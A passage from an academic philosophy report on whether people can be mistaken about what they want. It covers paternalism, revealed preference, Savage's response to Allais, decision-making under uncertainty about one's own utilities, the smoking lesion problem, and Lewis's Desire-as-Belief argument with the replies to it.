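It is less certain that the answers reveal what Polus wants. Callicles complains that Polus admitted only out of embarrassment that doing injustice is more shameful than suffering it. If Callicles is right, Polus was making a concession to the audience rather than stating what he believed. Socrates also takes for granted the beliefs he finds in everyone he questions and, as Brown and Shaw acknowledge, does not ask how people come to share them. If these beliefs come from a common upbringing, a person who reasons from them towards coherence may end up with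 her city's values rather than her own, which is the same problem as in *Brave New World*.

The tyrants are not present, and Socrates infers what they want from the people he has examined. Until a tyrant has had the chance to answer, Socrates is entitled only to a hypothesis, but he states it as knowledge.

### Being mistaken and being overruled

Suppose Bea satisfies every condition. She reminds Ada of the rehearsals, Ada can test the suggestion for herself, and Bea is right that Ada most wants to play music. Bea may then say that Ada will not be doing what she wants if she signs the contract, but it does not follow that Bea may hide it.

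Everyone, including Bea, agrees that she gives up what she most wants when she signs, and she even thinks signing is a mistake. Ada would still have no right to snatch the pen from her hand. If a want that the agent openly acknowledges does not authorise other people to enforce it, a hidden want does not authorise them merely by being real. Interference can also be permissible without any hidden want. If a government may compel people to accept protection against smallpox, which is one of Berlin's examples, the danger to them and to others can justify it, so nobody needs to pretend that those who refuse have secretly agreed.

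So Socrates can be right that a tyrant fails to do what he wants, and Berlin can still be right about what others may do in the name of a real self. Ada wants the career she prefers, but she may also want to discover and choose it herself, and Bea would frustrate that desire by hiding the contract. If Ada had asked her to hide it, that request would give Bea permission, even if Bea were wrong about the cello.

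## Decision theory for an agent unsure of its own preferences

In case A, Ada is sure that she most wants to be a lawyer. A more cautious Ada would assign a probability to being wrong, as she would with any other uncertain fact. Whether decision theory can represent this uncertainty depends on what a preference is.

Paul Samuelson, who began the theory of revealed preference in 1938, wanted to describe consumers' behaviour without assuming anything about their minds. On the strictest version of his approach, saying that someone prefers law to music means only that she chooses law when she could have either, so nobody can choose against her own preferences. As with Heathwood's behavioural sense of "want", Ada is still mistaken, but only in case B, where she mispredicts her own choices.

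Daniel Hausman holds instead that preferences are "total subjective comparative evaluations" (quoted in Isaacs and Levinstein, *Decision Theory Without Luminosity*). Such an evaluation is a mental ranking, and a person with a false belief may choose the option she ranks lower. *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Meacham and Weisberg 2011) similarly distinguishes preference as a disposition to behave in a certain way from preference as the state someone is in when she *truthfully* agrees that she prefers a show to an evening at home. Ada sincerely agrees that she prefers law, but she is mistaken, so she does not agree truthfully in this sense.

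The mental reading suits a theory used to give advice. Sugden (1991) contrasts the positivist's view of rational-choice theory with the view that it describes how people ought to choose. If whatever Ada did counted as what she preferred, anything she did would follow the advice to choose what she prefers, so the advice could not guide her.

### What choices reveal

Choices are still usually the best evidence an outsider has of someone's preferences, but they are evidence only in combination with the person's beliefs. Anyone who saw Williams's drinker pick up the glass of petrol, and didn't know he thought it was gin, would wrongly conclude that he wanted to drink petrol.

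An economist who sees Ada sign could explain her choice in three ways. Law might satisfy her more. Or she may love music but put her chance of success in it at 0.2 instead of 0.5. With her actual utilities from the earlier example, music then has an expected utility of 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 10 = 28, compared with 36 for law, so signing is the better choice even though she loves music. Or she may be wrong about what she wants.

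An agent may not be able to learn what it desires by observing more of its own choices. Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage each proved a representation theorem. If an agent's preferences between gambles meet certain conditions, such as transitivity (anyone who prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z* also prefers *x* to *z*), then there is exactly one set of credences, and one utility function apart from the choice of zero point and unit, on which those preferences maximise expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg argue that these need not be the agent's real credences and utilities, since one can also represent a cash machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic. In their example, a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes all of Moriarty's beliefs and desires but leaves his preferences, and so his behaviour, unchanged. He now wants Irene Adler to be in danger but keeps choosing what will protect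 her, and the theorem still assigns him his old credences and utilities.

Elliott (2021), in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, agrees with David Lewis that very different combinations of belief and desire can fit everything a person does. He thinks representation theorems seem to show otherwise only because of how they describe choices. To apply such a theorem to Ada's signature, an observer has to describe it as a gamble on particular outcomes, which requires already knowing what she thinks signing will lead to.

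### Savage corrects a choice

Savage once decided that he had preferred the wrong gamble, as Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020) recount in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*. He presented his axioms for rational choice at a conference in Paris in May 1952, and over lunch the French economist Maurice Allais asked him to choose between some imaginary gambles. In the version Savage later published, someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets.

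| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Savage, like many people, preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. The certain half a million in Gamble 1 seems too good to risk. In Gambles 3 and 4, one will probably get nothing either way, and an 11% chance of winning seems hardly better than a 10% chance, so the larger prize in Gamble 4 is more appealing.

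No utility function fits both preferences. Let *u* be the utility of $500,000, *v* the utility of $2,500,000, and 0 the utility of nothing. Preferring Gamble 1 requires that *u* > 0.1*v* + 0.89*u*, so 0.11*u* > 0.1*v*. Preferring Gamble 4 requires that 0.1*v* > 0.11*u*.

Savage resolved the conflict by comparing the gambles ticket by ticket. If the ticket is numbered 12 to 100, Gambles 1 and 2 pay the same, and so do Gambles 3 and 4. The choice matters only if the ticket is numbered 1 to 11, and then both pairs offer the same alternatives, $500,000 outright or a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000. Savage decided that he would want the outright gift, so he kept his preference for Gamble 1 and switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. "I have corrected an error," he wrote, although he admitted that he still felt drawn to his original answers.

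*The Noble Savage* (The Big Questions, 2010) quotes Leonard Savage's acknowledgement that in an important sense preferences, "being entirely subjective, cannot be in error". Savage thought that in a subtler sense they can be. In his example, a man buying a car for $2,134.56 considers adding a radio, which would bring the price to $2,228.41. The difference seems trifling to him until he reflects that if he already owned the car, he would never spend $93.85 on a radio for it.

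The inconsistency does not show which preference is mistaken, since Savage could also have restored consistency by switching to Gamble 2. Dietrich and colleagues make the same point about someone who chooses *x* over *y*, *y* over *z* and *z* over *x*. At least one of these choices must change, but the pattern does not identify which. They conclude that Savage reasoned soundly to a consistent set of preferences, but that his example does not support economists who claim to recover the "latent" preferences behind people's inconsistent choices. Allais denied that there was anything to correct. Mongin (2017) develops his argument and takes the paradox to concern the rationality of the agent more than that of the choices. People's answers also depend on presentation. Conversable Economist's *The Allais Paradox Revisited* (2022) quotes a finding that the pattern tends to appear when the payoffs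 are large and hypothetical and the middle prize is close to the top one, and tends to reverse when risky gambles split the probability equally between the best and worst outcomes. This is some reason to distrust quick answers like Savage's, but it does not favor his way of repairing them.

LessWrong's *The Utility Function Is Not Up For Grabs* allows two exceptions to the rule that rationality cannot constrain what people want. A person's supposed wants may be inconsistent, as Savage's were, or they may not reflect what the person actually wants. Ada's mistake is of the second kind. Savage's test would not detect it, because she could satisfy all his axioms while choosing by the wrong utilities.

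### Odds on one's own desires

Suppose Ada now has a credence of 0.9 that she wants law more and 0.1 that she wants music more. She treats her own utilities as unknown and averages over the possibilities.

| | Credence | Utility of law | Utility of music |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| If she wants law more | 0.9 | 10 | 4 |
| If she wants music more | 0.1 | 2 | 12 |
| Expected utility | | 9.2 | 4.8 |

Law has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2, and music has 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 12 = 4.8, so she signs. If she really wants music more, as in the original story, she gets 2 instead of the 12 she would have had from music.

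Finding out whether she wants law or music before she signs would be worth 1 unit of utility to her. She would sign and get 10 if she learned that she wanted law, and refuse and get 12 if she learned that she wanted music. Her expected utility would be 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 12 = 10.2, which is 1 more than she expects without the information. All of this gain comes from the one-in-ten chance that she would learn she wanted music and refuse, which would leave her 10 better off than signing. A summer with an orchestra would therefore be worthwhile if it settled the question and lowered her utility by less than 1.

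If an agent is wrong about each utility by at most *e*, she can lose at most 2*e* in a single choice, because she may overrate what she takes by *e* and underrate what she gives up by *e*. If Ada were certain that her utilities were 10 and 4 when they were really 2 and 12, she would be wrong by 8 each time, so she could lose at most 16, and she would in fact lose 10. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) extends this limit to a lifetime of choices by artificial agents that can rewrite themselves. If each period counts for γ times as much as the one before, such an agent can lose at most 2*e*/(1 − γ), or 20*e* when γ is 0.9, and this limit does not rise over time. Artificial agents with Bea's fault, which know their utilities but do not always choose the best action, can do far worse, because they may rewrite themselves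 badly, and their losses can then grow exponentially.

### The missing common scale

Multiplying both utilities by ten in the row where Ada wants music more makes law worth 20 and music 120 in that row. Law then scores 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 11 and music scores 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 120 = 15.6, so she should refuse the job.

This is disturbing because the new row describes the same preferences as the old one. As with temperature, the zero point and the unit of a utility function are arbitrary. A person with utilities of 2 and 12 makes the same choices, even between gambles, as a person with 20 and 120. The unit makes no difference when Ada knows her utilities, since it affects all her options alike. But to average over two possible utility functions, she needs an exchange rate between their units, and her preferences on either hypothesis do not supply one. Economists have the same problem when they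 try to add up different people's utilities.

She could look for something she would value equally on both hypotheses. Suppose she is sure how much a month's pay matters to her. If she wants law more, she would give up six months' pay to be a lawyer rather than a musician, and if she wants music more, she would give up ten months' pay for the reverse. With a month's pay as the unit, the gaps between the careers are 6 and 10, as in the original table, and she should sign. But someone who wants music more may also care less about money, in which case ten months' pay would represent a weaker desire than it seems to.

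She could instead stipulate that the gap between the best and worst option is the same size on each hypothesis. With only two options, she would then always choose the one that is better on the hypothesis she thinks more likely. This avoids the question, but it rules out the possibility that her love of music, if she has it, is a much stronger passion than the alternative.

Ada can compare the strengths of the two possible desires more easily than an economist can compare those of strangers, because both hypotheses are about her. If Smithies is right that the strength of a desire is the pleasure one would take in imagining its object, there is a fact about how the two compare. Baker's doubts about measuring desire suggest that the comparison may be rough, but that may be enough. If the odds are nine to one that she wants law more than music, she should sign unless music would matter to her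 more than nine times as much if she prefers music as law would if she prefers law.

### Which numbers are her will?

When Ada signs, she acts on scores of 9.2 and 4.8. If she really wants music more, her utilities are 2 and 12. An observer who inferred her utilities from her choices might well get 9.2 and 4.8, a mixture that matches neither hypothesis about her.

The mixture is a poor candidate for her will because it combines her desires with her opinions about them. If she learned overnight that she wants music more, her scores would change to 2 and 12, though her desires would be the same. The mixture shows what it is reasonable for her to do, but if acting against her will means frustrating her strongest desire, the standard must be her actual utilities.

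Isaacs and Levinstein argue that decision theory should use an agent's actual utilities for advice as well. They deny that our credences, utilities or available actions are "luminous", Timothy Williamson's term for a condition that a person can know to obtain whenever it obtains. The usual formulas refer to the utilities the agent has, not to the ones she thinks she has. Those formulas imply that Ada should choose music if she wants it more, however much she doubts that she does.

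They go further and propose that the agent should use the credences she would have if she took her actual credences, utilities and options for granted. Otherwise she will accept bets that she cannot win. Suppose Ada wants music more than law, but her credence that she wants law more is 0.9. Someone offers her a bet that pays $2 if she wants law more and loses her $1 if she does not. By her credences, the expected gain is $1.70, but her actual desires guarantee that she will lose.

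On her present credences, Ada should even welcome the proposal. She could expect 10.2 if she learned her utilities before choosing. Isaacs and Levinstein point out that she could expect the same 10.2 if her actual utilities determined her choice without her learning what they were.

The obvious objection is that she cannot follow such a rule on purpose. Frank Jackson, whom they quote, says that a guide to action must be "present to the agent's mind". Their agent would stake her life to win a nickel on a bet that her desires are exactly what they are, without knowing why, and she would probably expect to die. They answer that the usual theory can no longer guide her either, because she cannot apply a formula to utilities she does not know. She might as well, they conclude, be a sleepwalker who wins her bets. Ada is close to being one in case B, where she keeps accepting engagements and gets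 the 12 but could not explain why she accepts them.

This answer is only partly convincing. The mixture does guide someone who has credences about her utilities and knows roughly what they are. The rule "Act on your actual utilities" doesn't help Ada choose, because she is already trying to follow it. It works better as a standard of success. Like Williams's man with the petrol, Ada can choose rationally and still fail to get what she wants.

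### Preferences about preferences

Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory lets an agent assign both a credence and a utility to anything that can be true or false, including claims about its own preferences, such as "I prefer law to music." In "Preferences among Preferences" (1974), Jeffrey uses this to describe a smoker who prefers smoking to abstaining but would prefer to have the opposite preference. The post *Stanovich on CEV* quotes a more elaborate case from the psychologist Keith Stanovich, in which a smoker named John also has a third-order view, siding with his wish to prefer abstaining and against his preference for smoking.

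With some invented utilities, the smoker might look like this.

| | He smokes | He abstains |
|---|---:|---:|
| While preferring to smoke | 2 | 1 |
| While preferring to abstain | 0 | 5 |

A smoker craves cigarettes and would be miserable without them, so he smokes. If he preferred to abstain, he could do so in comfort and stay healthy, so he would take a pill that changed his preference.

But if a preference mattered only because of the action it led to, both rows would be 2 and 1. Preferring to smoke would then lead to the better result by his own standards, and he would be glad to have that preference. His higher-order preference can oppose his first-order one only because the craving is itself a burden. So he seems less like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who disowns his craving, and more like a man who wants to get rid of a headache.

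Ada may also mistake a higher-order preference for a first-order one. For example, she may think she wants to be a lawyer when she would only like to be someone who wants that, because such people seem more serious to her and her parents would be proud. If a friend persuaded her that she really wanted to play music and she was disappointed, her disappointment would be evidence about which desires she would like to have, but it would not show that the friend was wrong.

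### Preferences that nobody can know in advance

L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that a short trial cannot settle some choices. Some experiences teach a person something she could not have learned in any other way, as a first taste of durian does. Some also change what she cares about most. Having a child often does both. A woman deciding whether to have a child cannot assign a utility to motherhood by imagining what it would be like for her. Even if she could, becoming a mother might change the preferences on which she based her decision.

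Richard Pettigrew and others reply that she can treat the missing utility as one more unknown, as Ada does, and estimate it from what parents report. Paul thinks that someone who chose by consulting statistics about strangers would no longer be choosing from her own point of view. She suggests that people instead ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like. Pettigrew's method also needs a common scale for a woman's present utilities and those she might acquire.

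Ada's ignorance is different because she already has a strongest desire and has misidentified it. But Paul's argument implies a limit to what she can learn before she chooses. If she plays with an orchestra for a summer, she may learn that she wants to be a musician now but still not know what thirty years of it would be like or what she would want by the end.

### The smoking lesion

An agent who does not know what she wants can learn about her desires from what she does. Decision theorists disagree about whether she should take this into account when she chooses.

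In a standard example, a lesion causes cancer and also makes people more likely to smoke, but smoking itself does not cause cancer. Suppose that the pleasure of smoking has a utility of 10, that cancer has a utility of −100, and that everyone with the lesion, and nobody else, gets cancer. The lesion is present in 80% of smokers and 20% of nonsmokers.

Evidential decision theory, which Jeffrey developed, weights each outcome by its probability given that the agent performs the act. Smoking scores 10 − 0.8 × 100 = −70 and abstaining scores −0.2 × 100 = −20, so the agent should abstain. In causal decision theory, the probabilities depend on acts only as far as the acts affect the outcomes (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causal Decision Theory*). Smoking has no effect on the lesion. If *p* is the agent's credence that she has it, smoking scores 10 − 100*p* and abstaining scores −100*p*,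 so she should smoke whatever *p* is. Lewis (2012) sides with the causal theory in *Causal decision theory*, an essay from 1981. He argues that evidential theory recommends an irrational policy of managing the news, since abstaining here would give the agent better news about the lesion without changing whether she has it.

Defenders of the evidential theory have a reply, which Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, traces to Ellery Eells and Jeffrey. Presumably the lesion makes people smoke by making them want to. Suppose an agent notices that she has the craving, and 80% of people with the craving have the lesion. Whether she then smokes is no further evidence about the lesion, because she already knows she has the craving. Smoking scores 10 − 80 = −70 and abstaining −80, so even by the evidential theory she should smoke. Philosophers call this the "tickle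 defence" because any noticeable sign of the lesion, such as a tickle, would work as well as a craving.

Eells assumes that the common cause influences the agent's act only through her beliefs and desires, and that she knows what these are. According to Huttegger, Brian Skyrms showed that even this may not be enough, because an agent discovers her final attitudes only gradually, by deliberating. While she is undecided, smoking would still be bad news, so she leans towards abstaining. The surer she becomes of what she will do, the less she would learn from either act. Once smoking would raise her probability of having the lesion by only 0.1, the bad news exactly offsets the 10 that smoking is worth to her, and her deliberation stalls there with abstaining still the likelier choice. Huttegger develops other models of deliberation in which she reaches the causal answer. He thinks the theories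 still conflict when an agent expects not to be fully effective.

The tickle defence can fail for an agent who might slip. *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* considers a player who may settle on one move and make another by accident, when such slips tend to go with similar slips by his opponent. His beliefs and desires do not explain the slip, so knowing them would not remove the correlation. Lewis makes the broader point that the defence may work for a perfectly rational agent who knows herself but may fail for ordinary people, who are only partly rational. Something besides beliefs and desires may influence them, or they may be unable to tell how strong their beliefs and desires are until they act. Ada has the second problem. She doesn't know which career she wants more, so she has no tickle, and her choice gives her new information about her desires.

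### Robots that do not know what they like

Abram Demski's post *Smoking Lesion Steelman* argues that the original smoking lesion example is faulty. If everyone followed evidential decision theory, nobody would smoke, so smoking could not be evidence of the lesion. Demski repairs the example with robots that do not know their own utility functions. One part of each robot holds its beliefs, but none about its utilities. Another part combines those beliefs with the utilities to pick an action, and the robot cannot observe this process.

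Half the robots like smoking and get a utility of 10 from it, while the rest find it a nuisance and get −1. A hunter destroys every robot that likes smoking, whether or not it smokes, and every robot assigns its own destruction a utility of −100.

Under the causal theory, a robot that likes smoking should smoke, since its chance of destruction is the same either way. Under the evidential theory, smoking is a sign that the hunter is coming. It is a sign only if the robots that like smoking do it more often than the others, so the outcome has to be an equilibrium. A reader of the post worked out this equilibrium, assuming that all robots occasionally smoke at random. With equal numbers of each kind, the robots that like smoking do it one and a half times as often as the others, so a robot that smokes has a 60% chance of being one of them. For a robot that likes smoking, smoking scores 10 −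 60 = −50, and abstaining also scores −50. These robots almost always abstain, even though smoking would give them pleasure without raising their chance of destruction.

Another reader replied with a case that counts against the causal theory. Suppose that the robots no longer mind being destroyed. For a robot that likes smoking, smoking is worth 10 if the hunter comes, but −90 if the robot survives and becomes ill. For the other robots smoking is always worth −100, and abstaining is worth 0 to everyone. A robot that likes smoking is certain to meet the hunter, so it should smoke. Under the causal theory, it gives itself an even chance of being either kind, scores smoking at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40, and abstains. Under the evidential theory it smokes, because only a robot that likes smoking would ever choose to.

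The same reader thinks the robots calculate wrongly, because they treat their utilities as uncertain when they estimate the danger but use their actual utilities to score the results. A robot that was consistently unsure would average over both utility functions, as Ada does. In Demski's original case, both kinds of robot would then do the same sum, so their choices wouldn't show which kind they were. Smoking would score 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × (−1) = −45.5 and abstaining 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 0 = −50, so all the robots would smoke, including those that dislike it. This assumes that the utilities of the two kinds of robot are on a common scale.

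Isaacs and Levinstein propose that each robot should choose as if it took its actual utilities for granted, which does better in both cases. In the original case, a robot that likes smoking compares −90 with −100 and smokes, while one that dislikes it compares −1 with 0 and abstains. In the revised case, a robot that likes smoking compares 10 with 0 and smokes. None of the robots would know why it chose as it did. A third reader points out that a person in this position would have other evidence of what she likes, because she might feel a little warm at the thought of the cigarette. That feeling would be her tickle, much as Ada's happiness at rehearsals could be Ada's.

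If Ada would like to be the sort of person who wants to be a lawyer, signing the contract might be good news for her, because it is evidence that she is. This is a reason to sign according to the evidential theory, although signing will not make the work any more enjoyable. It is no reason to sign according to the causal theory unless signing would change what she wants. Baker's account suggests that it might, which would be a reason to expect a different desire later, but on the day she signs she would still be giving up what she most wants.

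## Whether desire is a kind of belief about the good

So far, this report has treated Ada's credences and utilities as two separate sets of numbers. If wanting something is the same as believing it good, her beliefs about what is good would fix her desires, and a rational agent could never think one thing best and want another more. The Appearance thesis, that everyone desires what seems good to them, would then be a requirement of rationality, and so would Davidson's principle that people want more what they judge better. In case A, Ada thinks law best but most wants music, so she would be irrational.

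David Lewis argued that there can be no law connecting desire with belief about the good. *Desire as belief* (Lewis 1999, first published in 1988) begins with a philosophy department choosing between two candidates. Neiss is your old friend and easy to work with. Meane is neither, but is slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that hiring him would be good, all things considered. Hume's opponents say that here a belief moves you against your desires. Lewis replies that some desires are warm, like your desire for a pleasant colleague, and others are cold, like your desire to hire the best candidate, and that nobody ever claimed only warm desires move us. The opponents can still answer that your cold desire to hire the best candidate is itself a belief about what is good.

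### The thesis in numbers

For any proposition A, such as that Ada becomes a lawyer, let A° (pronounced "A halo") be the proposition that A is good. According to Lewis's Desire-as-Belief thesis, every rational agent satisfies

V(A) = C(A°),

where V(A) is how desirable A is to her and C(A°) is her credence that A is good. If Ada is 70% sure that her becoming a lawyer would be good, she desires it to degree 0.7. Credences lie between 0 and 1, so desirabilities must too, which is allowed because their zero point and unit are arbitrary. To keep things simple, Lewis treats goodness as all or nothing.

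Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, stress that the thesis is about rational agents. It would be plainly false of people in general, who have all sorts of confused desires. Sam, who wants the wine although he thinks it best to abstain, is therefore not a counterexample. Bradley and Stefánsson also think a follower of Hume could accept the thesis. Michael Smith, a leading defender of the Humean theory, allows that rationality may require certain beliefs and desires to go together even though they are distinct states.

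### Lewis's argument

Lewis's simplest argument is in *Desire as belief II* (1996). Williams sets it out in steps in *Counterfactual desire as belief* (2010). Suppose Ada learns for certain that she will become a lawyer.

1. Before she learns this, V(A) = C(A°), by the thesis.
2. When she learns A, her new credence in any proposition is her old credence in it given A. This is conditionalisation, the standard Bayesian rule for learning. Her new credence in A° is therefore C(A° given A).
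3. The thesis holds for every rational state of mind, including her new one, so the new desirability of A is also C(A° given A).
4. Learning that A is true does not change how desirable A is. Bradley and Stefánsson call this assumption Invariance.
5. Therefore C(A°) = C(A° given A).

Lewis can support step 4 with Jeffrey's evidential theory, which calculates the desirability of A by weighting the value of each way A might come true by its probability given A. Learning A doesn't change those probabilities, so if the values also stay the same, the desirability of A does too.

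Step 5 means that A and A° are probabilistically independent. They might well be independent on Ada's credences today, but the argument applies to every credence function she could reach by learning, so they would have to remain independent whatever she learned.

Suppose she at first considers the four possible cases equally likely. A careers adviser she trusts completely then tells her that either she will become a lawyer or it would be good if she did. This rules out only the case in which neither is true, and she divides her credence equally among the other three.

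| | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| She becomes a lawyer, and it is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| She becomes a lawyer, and it is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| She does not, and it would have been good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| She does not, and it would not have been good | 1/4 | 0 |
| Credence that becoming a lawyer is good | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| The same credence, given that she becomes one | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The two credences in the last rows were equal until the adviser spoke. Ada is now more confident that becoming a lawyer is good only because it would have been good in the one remaining case where she does something else. If she then learns that she will become a lawyer, that case is ruled out and her credence falls back to 1/2. By the thesis, the desirability of becoming a lawyer also falls from 2/3 to 1/2, but Invariance allows no change.

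Ada could avoid the contradiction if she had been certain from the start whether becoming a lawyer would be good. Williams remarks that a thesis that held only in such cases would already have failed.

### Expected goodness

Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, replaces Lewis's thesis with the thesis that a rational person desires a thing, A, to the degree that she expects good from it. She calculates this by multiplying each degree of goodness the world might have by its probability given A, and adding the results. Ada's earlier figure of 36 for law is an example, if the utilities behind it measure how good the outcomes would be. These probabilities are already conditional on A, so learning A does not change them and the contradiction does not arise.

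Broome thinks that followers and opponents of Hume should both accept this thesis. They disagree only about whether people's desires ultimately determine how good an outcome is. Bradley and Stefánsson show that the thesis follows from Jeffrey's formula if one can sort possible worlds by how good they are, so it is hard to reject, but accepting it commits one to very little.

The formula no longer includes Ada's credence that becoming a lawyer is good, only her beliefs about how good the world would be overall if she became one. Williams finds it natural to also want an explanation of how the belief that giving this money to charity is good could move someone to give it.

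Lewis discussed a simpler relative of Broome's thesis, "Desire by Necessity", on which a rational agent desires A to the degree that she expects something objectively good to happen given A. According to Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, Lewis never tried to refute this thesis. He objected that it was not the view he had set out to attack, because it would make all rational agents want the same ultimate good. In *A triviality result for the "Desire by Necessity" thesis*, Ittay Nissan-Rozen later proved that the thesis and three other reasonable conditions can hold together only in trivial cases. The result does not show which of the four to give up.

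Bradley and Stefánsson argue separately that goodness comes in degrees. In their example, you are sailing with two friends, Ann and Bob, when both fall overboard. You are 90% sure that it would be good to save Ann, so by Lewis's thesis her rescue has a desirability of 0.9. But saving both is about twice as desirable as saving her alone, meaning that you would be indifferent between saving Ann for certain and a coin toss that saves either both or neither. Saving both should then have a desirability of about 1.8, but no credence can exceed 1. By the same reasoning, if six friends were in the water and saving all of them were six times as desirable as saving one, you could be at most one-sixth sure that it would be good to save any one of them.

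This example involves no learning at all, so nobody can answer it by revising the rules for changing one's mind.

Bradley and Stefánsson consider four other replies and reject them all. The example shows that Lewis's formula is flawed because it equates being more certain that something is good with thinking that it is better.

### Does learning that A is true change how desirable it is?

Bradley and Stefánsson also reject step 4. On the usual interpretation of Jeffrey's theory, the desirability of A measures how welcome the news of A would be, and something you already know isn't news. In Jeffrey's formula, the average of the desirabilities of A and not-A, weighted by their probabilities, equals the desirability of a tautology, which he sets at 0. Suppose someone values surviving the day 10 units more than not surviving it.

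| Credence that she will survive | Desirability of surviving | Desirability of not surviving |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 5 | −5 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | −9.9 |
| 1 | 0 | |

As she becomes more certain of surviving, the news that she will survive loses its value. Bradley and Stefánsson find the same idea in Plato's *Symposium*, where Socrates says that whoever desires something desires what he does not already have. They add that another negative result, in Arló-Costa, Collins and Levi's *Desire-as-Belief Implies Opinionation or Indifference* (1995), also relies on Invariance.

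This reply depends on what desirability measures. The gap between surviving and not surviving is 10 throughout the table, and only the zero point moves. A defender of Lewis could fix the zero point by holding the value of every complete outcome constant, as Williams does, and step 4 would then follow. The desirability of a tautology would then vary with how well the agent expected things to go, and Bradley and Stefánsson regard this interpretation of desirability as non-standard. But in *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability*, Stefánsson counts Jeffrey himself among those who assume Invariance or something close to it.

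Combining news value with Lewis's thesis also has the odd consequence that someone who became certain of surviving would have to lower her credence that surviving is good to the neutral point. Bradley and Stefánsson answer that only the numbers change, and that she still ranks survival above death. This is reasonable if the numbers only represent a ranking, but a credence that something is good seems to be more than a position in a ranking.

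Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, suggest avoiding step 4 by measuring desire with causal decision theory. In the smoking lesion example, an agent whose credence that she has the lesion is 0.5 scores smoking at 10 − 50 = −40. If she learns that she will smoke, her credence rises to 0.8, and smoking scores 10 − 80 = −70. Learning that she will smoke has made smoking less desirable, so Invariance fails. Lewis used the causal theory only to say which acts are worth choosing and kept the evidential theory as a measure of desirability. Byrne and Hájek object to separating the two.

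Williams replies that the causal theory only delays the problem. An agent who is certain how outcomes depend on her acts gives those outcomes the same weights under both theories, so Lewis's argument applies to her, and the thesis is supposed to hold for every rational agent. The argument does not apply to one version of the causal theory, which weights outcomes by what *would* happen if the agent acted, but Williams thinks this version is a terrible guide to action. Suppose the devil offers you one sweet for refusing to play and two for tossing a coin a great many times, but sends you to hell if every toss lands heads. On some theories of what would happen, it is true that the coin would not land heads every time. This version then gives hell no weight, which makes playing for the extra sweet the rational choice.

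### Could Ada learn what the adviser tells her?

Williams thinks the weakest point in Lewis's argument is the assumption that a rational agent could conditionalise on any proposition. The adviser's remark mixes a fact about Ada's future with a judgment of its value, and she may be unable to take it in without changing her other views about value. Anyone who makes this objection needs to explain what a rational agent can learn, and how.

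In *Desire-as-belief revisited*, Bradley and List (2009) construct a case in which the thesis and Invariance both hold. They separate purely factual propositions from purely evaluative ones and make the two kinds probabilistically independent, so learning facts never changes the agent's beliefs about value. Only mixed propositions bring the thesis and Invariance into conflict, such as the adviser's remark or the news that Ada will not both become a lawyer and find that it is good. If she learned the latter from the original four cases, her credence that becoming a lawyer is good would be 1/3, but her credence that it is good given that she becomes one would be 0.

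The drawback is that facts can no longer be evidence of value. Ada would presumably think better of the law if she learned that most lawyers love their work. Bradley and List accept that the separation is not always possible. They consider the thesis least objectionable when it applies only to complete descriptions of the facts, because whether such a description is good does not depend on any fact it leaves out. This restricted version is close to Broome's, since both concern whole outcomes.

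Byrne and Hájek also suggest that Lewis's result applies only to hyper-idealised agents. This would be an awkward defence of a thesis about rationality. Graham Oddie thinks that an ideal agent is precisely one whose desires are in harmony with her beliefs about the good, so the thesis would fail only for the agents it should fit best.

### Goodness that depends on who is judging

Lewis assumes that the sentence "becoming a lawyer is good" expresses the same proposition whatever Ada's state of mind. *Desire Beyond Belief* (Hájek and Pettit 2004) drops this assumption. When the adviser speaks, Ada's credence in the proposition the sentence originally expressed rises to 2/3, but the sentence may now express a different proposition, in which her credence is still 1/2, so the thesis and Invariance can both hold.

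Lewis objected that for almost any desire, one can find some proposition in which the agent's credence has the right value, but that this is no reason to call it the proposition that the desired thing is good. Hájek and Pettit answer that several established theories supply a reason. On the view that G. E. Moore called subjectivism, to call something good is to express the belief that one approves of it, so the truth conditions of "this is good" change with the speaker's attitudes.

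A familiar objection to subjectivism is that it rules out disagreement. If Ada calls the law good and Bea denies it, Ada reports her approval and Bea reports her disapproval, and both reports may be true. Hájek and Pettit reply that people who assume they have similar minds can treat a difference in approval as a sign that one of them has gone wrong, so they still have something to discuss. They concede that their proposal may be consistent with the spirit of Hume's view, since he presumably meant to separate desires from beliefs about a world independent of desire. Bradley and Stefánsson's example of Ann and Bob also counts against their thesis, because it has only two levels of goodness.

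Campbell argues that Lewis's four cases beg the question. He uses the thesis to derive that Ada's credence that A is good must equal a conditional credence, namely her credence that a good state of affairs obtains, given A. Learning A therefore cannot change it. But Lewis had argued in earlier work that no proposition's credence can always match a conditional credence in this way. Campbell replies that this earlier result is controversial and that relying on it would be a different argument from the one based on the four cases. If the result is correct, though, "A is good" does not express a fixed proposition that Ada could believe, and desire would not be a belief in the sense Lewis intended. Bradley and Stefánsson avoid the result by letting the content of claims about goodness shift as the agent learns, so their view is also a form of Hájek and Pettit's proposal.

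### Socrates and amounts of good

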